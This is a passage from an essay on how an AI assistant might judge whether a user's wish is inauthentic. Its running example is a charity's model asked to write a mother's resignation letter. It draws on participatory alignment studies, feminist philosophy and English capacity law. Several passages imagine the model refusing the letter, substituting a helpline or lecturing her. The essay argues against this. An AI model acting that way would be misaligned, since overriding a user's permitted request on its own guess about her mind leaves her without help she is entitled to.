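The charity might start from the idea that members should be safe, healthy and able to meet their basic needs. It would then ask them how leaving work affects each of these. One member may say that her wages are the only reason her husband's family treats her well. Another may say that her husband takes her wages, so she has lost sleep and gained nothing from the job. Khader criticises small-loan programmes for counting a woman's new income as empowerment even when it leaves her open to predation by her husband. An outsider who wrote "keeps her own income" into the criteria without asking the members would make the same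 mistake.

This method gives the charity enough of a standard to challenge a preference while leaving most of the detail to the people it affects. But the outsider still writes the first draft of the criteria, and Khader concedes that people who don't want even basic flourishing are a hard case for her. The method also assumes that the parties can talk to each other. An aid worker can meet with the women of a village, and a charity can meet with its members, but a developer can't meet with millions of users. AI companies have tried surveys and online voting instead.

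### Choosing who takes part

The affected community is the people whose preferences a criterion applies to, and the people who live with the results. For the charity, this certainly includes mothers whose relatives want them at home, and arguably colleagues whose prospects suffer when managers expect new mothers to leave. The in-laws are affected too, but they shouldn't get an equal vote on whether deferring to them is authentic.

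The best-documented public exercise sampled American adults in general and didn't select for any such community. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a constitution written from public input. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes down principles and a model learns to prefer answers that fit them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, and had to cast 30 votes (or vote on everything available) before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

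Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement *s* by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, a measure called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other accept a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers reached that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training.

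About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a stereotype benchmark. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

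These differences suggest that public input can change a model's behaviour. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows a given principle, and *C3AI* (2025) still described that question as uninvestigated. If the charity's members agree on a rule, the charity has to test whether the model follows it.

The choice of participants limits what such an exercise can settle. A national sample can show what Americans want from chatbots in general, but that doesn't settle when a service may doubt a mother's wish to resign. The team also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier pilot without the filter had produced poor data. A service for isolated women can't do that without excluding some of the people it exists for. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time for deliberation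 in such communities. They also couldn't balance the sample by race, since the survey company's tools didn't track it. At about the same time, Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussions with four historically under-represented groups in the United States, which is closer to what the charity needs.

Payment also affects who takes part. Huang and colleagues paid the people who later compared the finished models at least California's minimum wage, then $15.50 an hour. A similar rate would be a reasonable minimum for people who help write the criteria. But a woman with a four-month-old also needs childcare during the session, and perhaps a way to attend without her relatives asking where she has been. If the charity provides neither, it will mostly hear from members whose families already let them come and go freely.

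### Advising, deciding and what there is to decide

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a successor with wider geographical reach. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but didn't ask them to read it. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

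People agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had previously been trained on data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the document.

Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The company didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it says that changes to its highest-level rules are less likely to succeed. The exercise changed the text of the Model Spec, but *Collective alignment* doesn't measure whether a model's behaviour changed as a result.

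OpenAI had a fair reason for reviewing the proposals. Someone ranking answers to a single prompt can't see whether a permissive rule would help a propagandist reach millions of people. But the participants never got the chance to weigh that risk themselves. They were advisers, and they couldn't find out whether OpenAI had understood their advice. Huang and colleagues gave votes a more direct effect by using the scores to select the principles, although the researchers decided which statements were eligible and where to stop.

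When an organiser reports only how many people took part, it is easy to mistake consultation without power for participation. Huang and colleagues cite a distinction between inclusion and participation: a language model's training data includes the writing of many people who have no say in how the model behaves. The charity can avoid a milder version of this by telling members in advance which questions their vote will settle. Before it adopts anything, it should show them the final wording and the model's answers to some sample requests. If it rejects a proposal, it should publish the proposal and the reasons for rejecting it.

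Besides voting on the criteria, members should have a say in what evidence the model may use, such as old conversations or a member's religion, and in what it may do once it flags a preference as possibly inauthentic. These questions depend on one another. Members might accept a broad criterion if the model may only ask a question in response, but reject it if the model may withhold the letter. Neither company's exercise handled these connections well. OpenAI's participants judged behaviours in isolation, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles that the public had approved separately.

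Whether members should decide or only advise depends on the question. The charity remains legally responsible for its service, so it can't hand over every safety decision. But if it adopts a rule that treats members' own wishes as inauthentic, it is claiming to know them better than they know themselves, and it has little standing to impose such a rule against their vote.

### Reopening the criteria, and juries made of models

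A rule that suits members this year may not suit them later. An employer might introduce long career breaks, or new mothers might join whose families and worries are different. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, lists frequent shifts in public opinion among the problems OpenAI encountered in its earlier experiments with democratic input. The charity could review its criteria every year, and sooner if many members complain or their circumstances change.

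Repeating a large exercise is expensive, and Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a cheaper way to update. The system first collects many people's choices between pairs of answers. From these it learns a small set of basis functions, V, each of which scores an answer on some dimension along which people's preferences differ. It also learns a set of weights for each person, *w*ₙ, showing how much each dimension matters to her. Together they form a reward model, a program that predicts how highly she would rate an answer:

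*R*ₙ = *w*ₙV

When a request arrives, a language model drafts several answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the jury, the developer recruits new people and asks them a small selection of the original questions. The system leaves V unchanged and fits only the new people's weights, which takes little compute. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons per person can be enough.

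She also proposes a sliding window, which keeps only the jurors recruited in the last ω rounds. The gap between the jury's values and the population's then has an upper bound with three parts: errors in estimating each juror's weights, chance variation in which jurors are recruited, and staleness. Staleness is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, where δ is the most that the population's values can move between rounds, so a five-round window limits it to 2δ. A longer window gives a larger jury but raises the limit on staleness.

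The proposal calls for real annotators, but the juries in Freedman's test were simulated. She created annotators for the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries by manually setting how much each group cared about six moral concerns, including equality, authority and purity. A language model wrote the answers they voted on. Depending on the century, the fitted reward models ordered 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs the way the simulated annotators would.

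The voting results are a reason not to treat counting votes as neutral. Freedman drew juries of 30 that mixed all three centuries and had them vote on a question about gender equality. Two of the four voting rules most often chose the answer favoured by the sixteenth-century jury, and the other two most often chose the twentieth-century jury's. The test doesn't measure what anyone in the sixteenth century believed or what mothers want now.

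A jury of invented people involves no participation. A jury modelled on real people is better because their actual choices shaped the votes, but it is still closer to a forecast of their opinions than to participation. A mother who once compared twenty pairs of answers doesn't know that a model of her preferences is being used to vote today. She can't object that the question is badly framed, or change her mind after hearing another member's story. V is also fixed, so if none of its original dimensions captures the humiliation of having a machine query her family life, no choice of weights can represent it. Freedman's bound doesn't count this loss, because it compares each juror with the closest match that V allows.

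Freedman warns that without transparency or public input into choices such as the jury's composition and the voting rule, the results could seem democratically legitimate but be unrepresentative. The charity could reasonably use such a jury between meetings to spot rules that may have become outdated, but members would still have to make the changes.

The proposal in *Living constitutions* (2026) would be easier for a charity to copy. It would mark each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay on the record. The evidence is again a simulation, in which the process withstood a citizenry where half the members were bad actors, provided that 75 percent of a smaller deliberative body had good intentions. This gives some reassurance about sabotage, but it doesn't show that real people would find the process fair.

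### Who speaks for a community

Even a consultation that gives real people real influence can miss those it most needs to hear from. *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States* (Deveaux, 2006) examines a British case in which the government had to distinguish a genuine choice from a forced one. Rukhsana Naz, a nineteen-year-old British Pakistani woman, was murdered by her mother and brother in 1998. Her family had forced her to marry at fifteen, and she had become pregnant by her boyfriend. In 1999 the Home Office set up a working group on forced marriage. Its members were prominent Britons of South Asian descent, several of them from women's organisations.

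The group consulted widely with South Asian community organisations, which condemned the use of force and asked for more help for girls and women at risk. But they strongly defended arranged marriage and resented any confusion of it with forced marriage. The final report, *A Choice by Right* (2000), put forced marriages at about 1,000 a year, roughly a tenth of arranged marriages in Britain. It distinguished arranged from forced marriage by whether both parties consented.

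Almost everybody had a reason to like this test. Women's services could insist that nobody may force a woman to marry, more traditional organisations could reassure a suspicious public, and the government kept the cooperation of community leaders. But as Deveaux argues, the test left out women who agree to a match because they fear their parents will disown them. The report recognised that families exert emotional pressure, but it relied so heavily on the act of consent that it said little about the more routine kinds. British courts had shown more interest in these, and a 1982 case had established that the threat of social ostracism could amount to duress.

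Women had seats in this process and did not rely only on male leaders to speak for them. The representative of Southall Black Sisters, a women's rights group, nevertheless resigned on the eve of the final report because she thought some of the proposals would further disempower women in abusive families, whom her organisation helped. Her concerns went on the record, but she had no power to block the proposals.

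Deveaux thinks that strict standards of autonomy would condemn too many customs, and that a woman can accept a match under heavy pressure and still secure things she values, such as her family's support. She therefore doesn't conclude that the state should have scrutinised every arranged marriage for signs of inauthentic consent. She would look beyond consent to how women accept, revise or resist a custom, which she treats as evidence of whether it is legitimate. Some women refuse a match or insist on finishing a degree first. Others place their own advertisements for a husband, which gives them a much more central role in the arrangement.

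The charity can use this approach by asking members how they have dealt with their relatives' demands and what help they wanted at the time. Members will probably answer these questions more frankly than a question about whether deference to in-laws is authentic, which invites them to defend their families. The charity should also hold separate, private sessions for younger women. Deveaux notes that senior women in a household can have considerable power, and a mother-in-law who speaks for "the women of the community" may be the person whose influence is in question. If one group of members disagrees with the final criteria, the charity should print their objections next to the criteria.

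Conduct is still ambiguous evidence. A woman who never objects may be content, or she may have good reason to fear objecting. Deveaux therefore insists on safe houses, support for women who refuse or leave, and laws against force. If members can refuse their relatives safely, their conduct will give the charity better evidence of what they want.

### When most people doubt a minority's wishes

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants favour govern everybody. Huang and colleagues chose their consensus score partly to prevent this, and it does protect a large opinion group from being outvoted by a larger one. But the software formed those groups from voting patterns across all the statements, so people who share an unusual family life would not necessarily have formed a group of their own.

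Suppose that 30 of the 1,002 participants had been mothers living with their in-laws, spread proportionately across the two opinion groups. Participants vote on a rule that an AI system should doubt a woman's wish to leave work if her in-laws suggested it. If all 30 mothers rejected the rule and everyone else accepted it, about 97 percent of each group would still agree, and the rule would score 0.97 × 0.97, or roughly 0.94. The highest score in the real exercise was 0.96, so the rule would have entered the constitution near the top even though every woman it affected had rejected it.

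The remedy is to count the affected group separately. If the organisers multiplied the score by the 30 mothers' own rate of agreement, the score would fall to zero. In practice, the organisers would need to recruit many more than 30 mothers, because so few people can't represent every household of this kind. A simpler version would require a majority of the affected group, voting privately, to approve any criterion that treats that group's wishes as suspect.

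If a group has this veto, its most powerful members might use it to block help for the others. The veto should therefore cover only judgments of inauthenticity. It shouldn't stop the service from giving members information or responding to signs of violence. Deveaux places a similar limit on her own approach, which doesn't allow anyone to force members of a group to comply with practices they reject.

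Sometimes the affected group will be split. If half of the mothers who live with their in-laws think deferring to them is a warning sign and half find the idea insulting, the charity should record the criterion as contested and leave it switched off. The model would then write the woman's letter without treating her in-laws' opinion as a reason to doubt that her preference is authentic.

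## Explanations to rule out before calling a preference inauthentic

Suppose the charity's members do agree that the model may doubt a member's wish to leave work if leaving would threaten her basic well-being and she seems to have absorbed her relatives' view of mothers. The resignation letter could easily seem to meet this criterion, but a woman who can't find affordable childcare might send the same letter, as might one who is keeping her side of a deal with her in-laws. The charity needs a check for such cases before the model treats the criterion as met.

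Critics of aid work have already identified much of what such a check should look for. Feminist and postcolonial writers objected that outsiders attributed poor women's behaviour to the control patriarchal cultures had over their minds. Khader takes this objection to be about practice as well as portrayal, because outsiders who rely on the stereotype misperceive the lives they want to improve and may recommend useless or objectionable help. Her 2011 book on adaptive preferences describes three mistakes of this kind, and a reviewer can check for each one when a request is flagged.

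### Choices that circumstances force

Khader calls one of the mistakes "psychologizing the structural." An observer sees what someone chose and assumes she wants it all things considered, when she may only be making the best of a bad situation. Her choice shows how she ranks the options she had, but not how she would rank one she didn't have.

Baber uses her own diet as an example. She has stopped craving bread and cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but she would eat both if they didn't make her gain weight. Anyone who saw only her shopping basket would conclude that she preferred tofu.

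Baber also objects to Nussbaum's account of what Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, was thinking. Nussbaum suggested that Jayamma seemed to have no concept of herself as a person with rights. Baber calls this highly speculative because, by Baber's account, Nussbaum had never discussed rights with Jayamma. A language model can just as easily write an inner monologue for any user, and the monologue will sound plausible whether or not it is true.

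Suppose a user whose child's nursery closes at six is offered a promotion to a job that finishes at seven. She asks for an email turning it down and adds that she is "not the ambitious type". The model might conclude that she has learnt to think little of herself, when the real obstacle may be the nursery's hours. If so, she needs help asking for an earlier finish, and encouragement to be more ambitious would only annoy her. She might still turn the promotion down if the nursery closed at eight, and the model can't tell from her request whether she would.

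### Trade-offs that someone else has imposed

Another mistake is to treat a person's flourishing as a single quantity, so that someone who accepts a serious loss in one part of her life seems not to value herself. Khader's example is a woman who risks exposure to HIV because she doesn't want to anger her husband. Khader thinks the woman has made a rational decision to accept the risk, because she could lose her income and physical security if she refused. An observer who overlooks this might think that she doesn't care about infection or can't stand up for herself.

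Cudd finds the example odd. Physical security might matter most here, in which case the woman is choosing the lesser of two immediate evils, since she could die sooner from hunger or assault than from HIV. Her choice would then be another one forced by circumstances. The two mistakes overlap, but imposed trade-offs are worth checking for separately, because a reviewer who knows only that a choice was forced may not ask what the woman is getting in return, or who decided that she must accept this risk to get it.

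A member might want help with a grovelling apology to her mother-in-law for a quarrel that she says she didn't start. Her mother-in-law looks after the baby three days a week and has stopped coming since the quarrel, so the member may be apologising to keep her job. Without that context, the request looks like the submissiveness that the charity worries about. If the model toned down the apology to protect her dignity, she might lose the childcare that lets her work.

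### Neither prisoners nor dupes

Many choices combine things a person wants with things she doesn't. Narayan (2002) illustrates this in *Minds of Their Own* with the Sufi Pirzada women, who veil in public. They complain about the limits on their education and movement, and say that the burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather and that they can't see properly and trip into drains. They call themselves "frogs in a well" because they know so little of what happens around them.

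They also have reasons to wear it. For many of them, the burqa is part of who they are, and going without it would be more uncomfortable than the heat. It also brings standing and has practical advantages. A woman in a hurry can go out without changing her old housework clothes. She can also tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and sneak off to the cinema with a friend, and he won't recognise her if he passes her in the street.

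The Pirzada women's opinions of veiling vary as much as other women's opinions of the customs they live with. Narayan uses this variety to argue against two stereotypes of veiled women. The "prisoner of patriarchy" veils only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" veils because she accepts everything her culture teaches about women. People who imagine a prisoner assume that other women would react exactly as they would, while people who imagine a dupe assume that other women are completely different from them. Both groups expect all veiled women to think alike.

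Narayan describes what such women do as "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase associated with the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. A woman complies with some demands because she has a real stake in what compliance brings, such as her elders' approval and her reputation. She negotiates the rest where she can, though women vary greatly in how much they can negotiate. Narayan compares the result to a bundle of goods that the woman can't take apart. The woman still chooses the bundle, though she would drop some of its contents if she could. Narayan therefore wants feminists to notice both the constraint and the choice.

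An assistant asked to write the woman's resignation letter could make either error. It might take her for a prisoner and give her a helpline number instead of the letter, or take her for a dupe and explain sexism to her when she already understands it better than the assistant does. She may instead have agreed to spend a few years at home in return for her in-laws' help with a house deposit, and be clear about what she dislikes in the arrangement.

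Narayan also suggests that people may see their situation more clearly when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. She knew women in India who gave in to strong pressure to accept arranged marriages, and she judges that some of them had a realistic idea of what they were agreeing to and why. This is one observer's impression of her acquaintances, but it raises a problem for a classifier that searches messages for explicit signs of family pressure. The woman who writes that her in-laws think a mother belongs at home has already noticed the pressure. A woman who has absorbed the same opinion without noticing might write only that she is ready for a change, and the classifier would miss her.

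The Pirzada women may know what they give up in the bargain, but that may not be enough. Their upbringing may have taught them how much their elders' approval should matter, which affects what they will accept in return for it. Narayan's examples don't rule this out, but they do show that outward compliance is poor evidence of uncritical belief. Her argument also doesn't mean that every woman who complies is bargaining. Some are coerced, and they don't meet her minimal standard of autonomy. A coerced woman whose husband reads her messages might write the same things a willing woman would.

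### Difference mistaken for deprivation

The remaining mistake on Khader's list is confusing difference with deprivation, which means failing to see that people can flourish in ways the observer doesn't recognise. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power*, explains how well-meaning people come to make this mistake. Someone from a place where most people eat rice might argue that everybody is entitled to rice, when the defensible claim is that everybody is entitled to adequate nutrition. People may not be able to tell which parts of an ideal are local habits until they meet others who live differently.

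Her main example comes from the historian Joan Scott's work on the French campaign to ban Muslim headscarves in public schools. Many French people were outraged that young women were covering their beautiful faces. Scott thinks they mistook their own conventions about how men and women should interact in public for a requirement of justice between the sexes. Some Muslim feminists say they find it empowering not to have to be sexual in public. Scott regards both sets of conventions as patriarchal, so a person can recognise the French mistake without approving of headscarves.

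An observer can also fixate on one striking custom and overlook everything else they know. Sondra Hale presented a paper to an American audience that described Sudanese women's higher rates of employment and political representation in the 1960s. Although Hale wasn't defending infibulation, a severe form of genital cutting, the audience became so fixated on it that they couldn't consider the rest of her evidence. Similarly, if a user mentions an arranged marriage early in a long conversation, that could affect how a model interprets her later questions about her pension.

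Suppose a member asks for a monthly budget in which her whole salary goes to her mother-in-law, who keeps the accounts for a household of seven. A model trained mostly on writing by people with their own bank accounts might flag this as financial abuse. The reviewer can test this by substituting a more familiar arrangement, such as a couple who pay both salaries into a joint account that one of them manages. If the model wouldn't flag the couple's request, it shouldn't flag hers solely because someone else manages her money.

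The substitution doesn't prove that the arrangement is harmless, because people also use joint accounts to control their partners. The test in both households is whether the woman can get money when she needs it. Khader insists that her argument isn't relativist, and an assistant shouldn't excuse real deprivation by calling it culture. It should check whether the woman has what she needs, such as access to money, even if it takes a form the designers didn't expect.

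### What outsiders get wrong about disability

People can misread a life in this way even within their own culture. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon starts from growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. Many also refuse cures. Non-disabled people often find this so hard to believe that it is called the disability paradox. If they explain it by deciding that hardship has deformed disabled people's preferences, they can go on thinking of disability as a tragedy, but they dismiss the people who know most about it. Begon warns that such unjustified mistrust can be a serious epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge.

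She still keeps the idea of adaptive preferences, because if everyone took satisfaction at face value, mistreatment might continue for lack of complaints. She proposes asking what an observer wants to use the preference for. She calls a preference well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests because it results from an influence that is hidden from them and that they wouldn't endorse, and justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what society owes them.

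Begon imagines a disabled person who decides against university because the available institutions tend to be exclusive and unaccommodating. This choice is rational and a good guide to the person's interests as things stand, so it isn't well-being adaptive. But it is justice adaptive, because they would prefer an accessible university and nobody should treat their decision as a sign that justice has been done. The case is different for a woman who gave up her dream of being a scientist because a sexist teacher had subtly undermined her. She doesn't share his view that women aren't cut out for science, so if she found out what had happened, it could no longer explain her preference to her. There is some reason to doubt that this preference serves her interests.

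Begon concludes that nobody should divide people, or even preferences, into adaptive and non-adaptive for all purposes. If the disabled applicant asks an assistant to write to the university declining a place, the assistant has no reason to doubt the request. But if an AI system summarised such letters for the university by reporting that disabled applicants weren't interested in studying there, it would misuse the same preference. A permanent "adaptive" label in a user's profile would hide the difference between these two uses.

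The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes suggests that a preference is unreliable when it clearly conflicts with the rest of a person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. A model could look for such conflict in the emotional tone of a user's messages. Begon objects that women who have absorbed everyday sexism may feel no conflict at all, and that people are often anxious about things they want on the whole. The mother of a four-month-old might dread sending a resignation letter even though she is sure about it.

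### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

The word "preference" covers several states of mind. Engel's *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing the word with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values", to prevent inappropriate interventions and clarify the burdens that changing places on a person. Engel thinks adaptive values are the most troublesome, because people's values are central to their sense of meaning and identity. Trying to transform them is likely to cause inner conflict and distress and to weaken the person's agency. Some people also hold certain values sacred, so that even deliberating about them is a violation.

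Engel was writing about development programmes. The following table applies the division to the woman who wants to resign.

| What may have adapted | What she might write | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | "My firm would never give me a year off." | Explain what leave she may be entitled to and how to check |
| A choice | "The nursery costs more than I earn." | Write the letter and mention help with childcare costs |
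| A desire | "I used to miss work, but now I never think about it." | Write the letter and mention that leave would give her time to see whether the feeling lasts |
| A value | "A baby needs its mother at home." | Write the letter; if it disagrees, do so openly and briefly |

The same sentence can express a value, a factual belief, or both. A woman who writes that a baby needs its mother at home might be expressing a value, or she might believe that nurseries damage babies' development. If she holds the belief, the assistant can tell her what research has found, which is much less intrusive than questioning her idea of a good mother. But she may keep the value after she gives up the belief. An assistant that kept citing studies until she changed her mind would be trying to change her values while claiming only to inform her.

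### How the public judges a similar case

Members of the public seem less inclined than some philosophers to treat a woman who accepts mistreatment as a dupe. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Urna Chakrabarty and eight colleagues surveyed people about a woman who endures domestic violence, and respondents tended to see her attitudes as rational and free. The researchers also asked about the right course of action and who was to blame, and they varied the cultural setting of the story. Answers varied with respondents' gender and political orientation, but the cultural setting made no difference.

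People may still confuse difference with deprivation despite this result. A survey can miss a small effect, and the story wasn't well suited to finding this one. It was about domestic violence, which is harmful in any setting, while Khader is concerned with practices that look harmful because they are unfamiliar. A story about veiling or pooled wages would be a better test. Even if people react the same way to a story in two settings, a language model might not, so a designer would have to test the model itself.

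The survey also found some tendency to blame the victim. An assistant that stops treating a woman as a dupe could make this mistake instead, reasoning that the violence is partly her fault because she chose to stay. Her decision to stay can be entirely reasonable, and her husband is still wholly to blame for hitting her.

### Questions for a flagged request

A reviewer can check for ordinary explanations in a sample of flagged conversations, and a system can do the same before acting on a flag. If an ordinary explanation is still possible, the model has no grounds for treating the preference as inauthentic.

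The conversation and the system's design are usually enough to answer these questions:

1. Which parts of the explanation come from the user's own words, and which did the system add?
2. Has she already mentioned the pressure or the costs herself?
3. Would the request raise the same doubt if it described an equivalent practice that the designers know well?
4. Is the doubt about a belief, a choice, a desire or a value?
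5. Will the judgment affect only the reply to her, or also someone's view of what she is owed?

Text alone cannot answer these, unless she happens to have volunteered the information:

6. What would she choose if the money, the hours or the other people involved were different?
7. What is she getting in return for what she gives up, and who set those terms?
8. Does her way of life give her what she needs, even if it does so in an unfamiliar form?
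9. Could she refuse safely, and is she free to write what she thinks?

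## How much evidence the judgment needs

A reviewer can rarely answer all nine questions about the resignation letter, so the charity has to decide in advance what the model does when answers are missing. If the model writes the letter only when there is enough evidence that the wish is the woman's own, everything she leaves out counts against her, and a two-line message looks worse than a long one. If it writes the letter unless there is good evidence that the wish isn't hers, she isn't penalized for being brief.

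Courts, doctors and social workers make a similar judgment when they assess whether an adult with, for example, dementia or a learning disability can make a particular decision. Their rules are the best-tested model of who should have to prove what.

### Five principles from capacity law

In England and Wales the rules come from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which opens with five principles:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
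2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.
3. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.
4. Anyone who acts for a person who lacks capacity must act in her best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether a less restrictive course would achieve the same purpose.

According to the official notes to the Act, practicable steps could include finding a place where the person is comfortable or asking an expert to help her express her views.

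The rule about unwise decisions prevents a circular argument. Without it, a doctor could reason that no competent patient would refuse this operation, so a patient who refuses it must be incompetent. The charity's model would be using the same circular reasoning if it took the woman's wish to resign as evidence that her in-laws had worn her down, and then cited their influence as the reason to doubt her wish.

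Whoever claims in court that a person lacks capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Courts also assess capacity for a particular decision. Someone may be unable to manage an investment portfolio but able to decide where to live, which is another reason not to attach a permanent label to a user's profile.

The legal test for capacity is no use for detecting inauthentic preferences, because it doesn't consider how a person came to want something. It covers only whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, and whether any inability comes from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. The woman who is resigning would almost certainly pass, however much her in-laws have influenced her. A designer can copy the burden of proof from capacity law but will need other criteria for judging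 authenticity.

### Whether anyone may set a person's wishes aside

Once someone lacks capacity, the Act lets other people decide in her best interests, even against her wishes. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. The UN committee that monitors the convention takes this to rule out the Act's approach. Its *General Comment No. 1* (2014) called on states to replace substitute decision-making, where somebody else decides, with supported decision-making, where the person decides with help. Under the comment, if her supporters can't find out what she wants after a real effort, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her interests.

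The committee objects to capacity tests partly because they are applied mainly to disabled people. It also objects that those who use the tests presume to assess the inner workings of the human mind accurately, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

Defenders of the Act reply that some people would come to serious harm if nobody could ever overrule them. They add that a person's will and her preferences can conflict. During a psychotic episode, a patient may refuse a drug that she asked, while well, to be given at such times. Anyone who follows her earlier request is judging that it represents her better than her refusal does. The committee's approach would therefore still require some judgments about authenticity, though far fewer.

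The objection about reading minds applies more strongly to an AI assistant than to a psychiatrist, who can at least examine the patient and come back the next day. The reply about serious harm is weaker for an assistant. A doctor who accepts a refusal may have to watch a patient die, but if an assistant drafts a resignation letter, the woman can still decide not to send it. A designer can conclude that a chat assistant needs a stronger case for an override than a hospital does without settling the dispute over Article 12.

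### How professionals have applied the principles

A House of Lords select committee reviewed the Act in 2014 and found wide support for it but poor compliance. Many professionals treated compliance as optional. The committee blamed a paternalistic culture in health care and a risk-averse culture in social care.

It also found that care workers widely misunderstood the presumption of capacity. Some used it to justify doing nothing, which left vulnerable adults at risk. An assistant could fail in the same way if it wrote the letter for a woman who had just described being hit, but cited respect for her autonomy as a reason not to raise the violence with her. The presumption is about who makes the decision and does not justify withholding help.

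The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards are the checks that apply when a hospital or care home confines someone who lacks capacity. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, called for their urgent replacement. Parliament passed a new scheme, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Liberty Protection Safeguards 2026 consultation announced*, ministers planned to introduce it in 2020, postponed it several times and never brought it into force. In October 2025 the government promised a consultation for the first half of 2026.

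### Contentment as evidence of consent

On 2 June 2026, before any new scheme arrived, the UK Supreme Court overruled a 2014 decision known as *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Under *Cheshire West*, a person who lacked capacity to decide where to live couldn't validly consent to being confined there. If she was under continuous supervision and control and wasn't free to leave, the state had deprived her of her liberty. According to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*, that finding gave her two independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge the arrangements in court.

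The Supreme Court held that a person without legal capacity may still give or withhold valid consent for this purpose. She needs enough awareness of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer that she consents.

The ruling gives more weight to the wishes of people whose wishes the law had discounted. But assessors may no longer check on a resident who seems content, and this alarmed disability charities. Their worry resembles Sen's about the poor man who has learnt to be satisfied. Someone who has spent thirty years in institutions may be happy with a locked door because she has never been free to come and go.

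The health department's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance isn't automatically consent. It advises staff to ask "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?" and to watch for sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and the feeling of being a burden. Staff should also read the person's notes and talk to their family and carers, and may need to visit several times.

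Judges have been cautious about inferring consent from unclear evidence. *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), by the law firm Weightmans, describes a woman in supported living who had "said lots of different things to different people at different times". The judge drew no inference about her consent and found that she was deprived of her liberty. Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* reports on a sixteen-year-old whom at least three staff supervise around the clock behind locked doors. He regards the placement as home and returns willingly after seeing his family. The judge called the case finely balanced and decided that the arrangements were care rather than confinement. But he would not have found valid consent, because the boy's trust in his carers didn't show that he understood the restrictions.

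Further reform is uncertain. Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* reports that ministers have announced no plans to legislate in response to the ruling, though they promised more guidance for autumn 2026. The British Institute of Human Rights notes in *AGNI* that the guidance issued after the judgment didn't mention the promised consultation. Lower courts have issued a growing number of decisions, but Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) cautions that the vast majority depend on their particular facts and set no precedent.

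Both bodies of law place the burden on whoever would take a protection away. A person keeps control of a decision when there is doubt about her capacity, and keeps the safeguards when there is serious doubt about her consent to confinement. The charity can apply the same rule to the resignation letter. The model should write the letter if it is unclear whether the wish is really the woman's, and should still tell her where to get help if it is unclear whether she is safe.

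### What "Who's in Charge?" measured

A classifier's only evidence is the transcript. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest large-scale evidence of what a classifier can find there. It used Anthropic's models to grade 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

They wanted to know how often an assistant might disempower its user. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with those values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, so a passing wish doesn't count.

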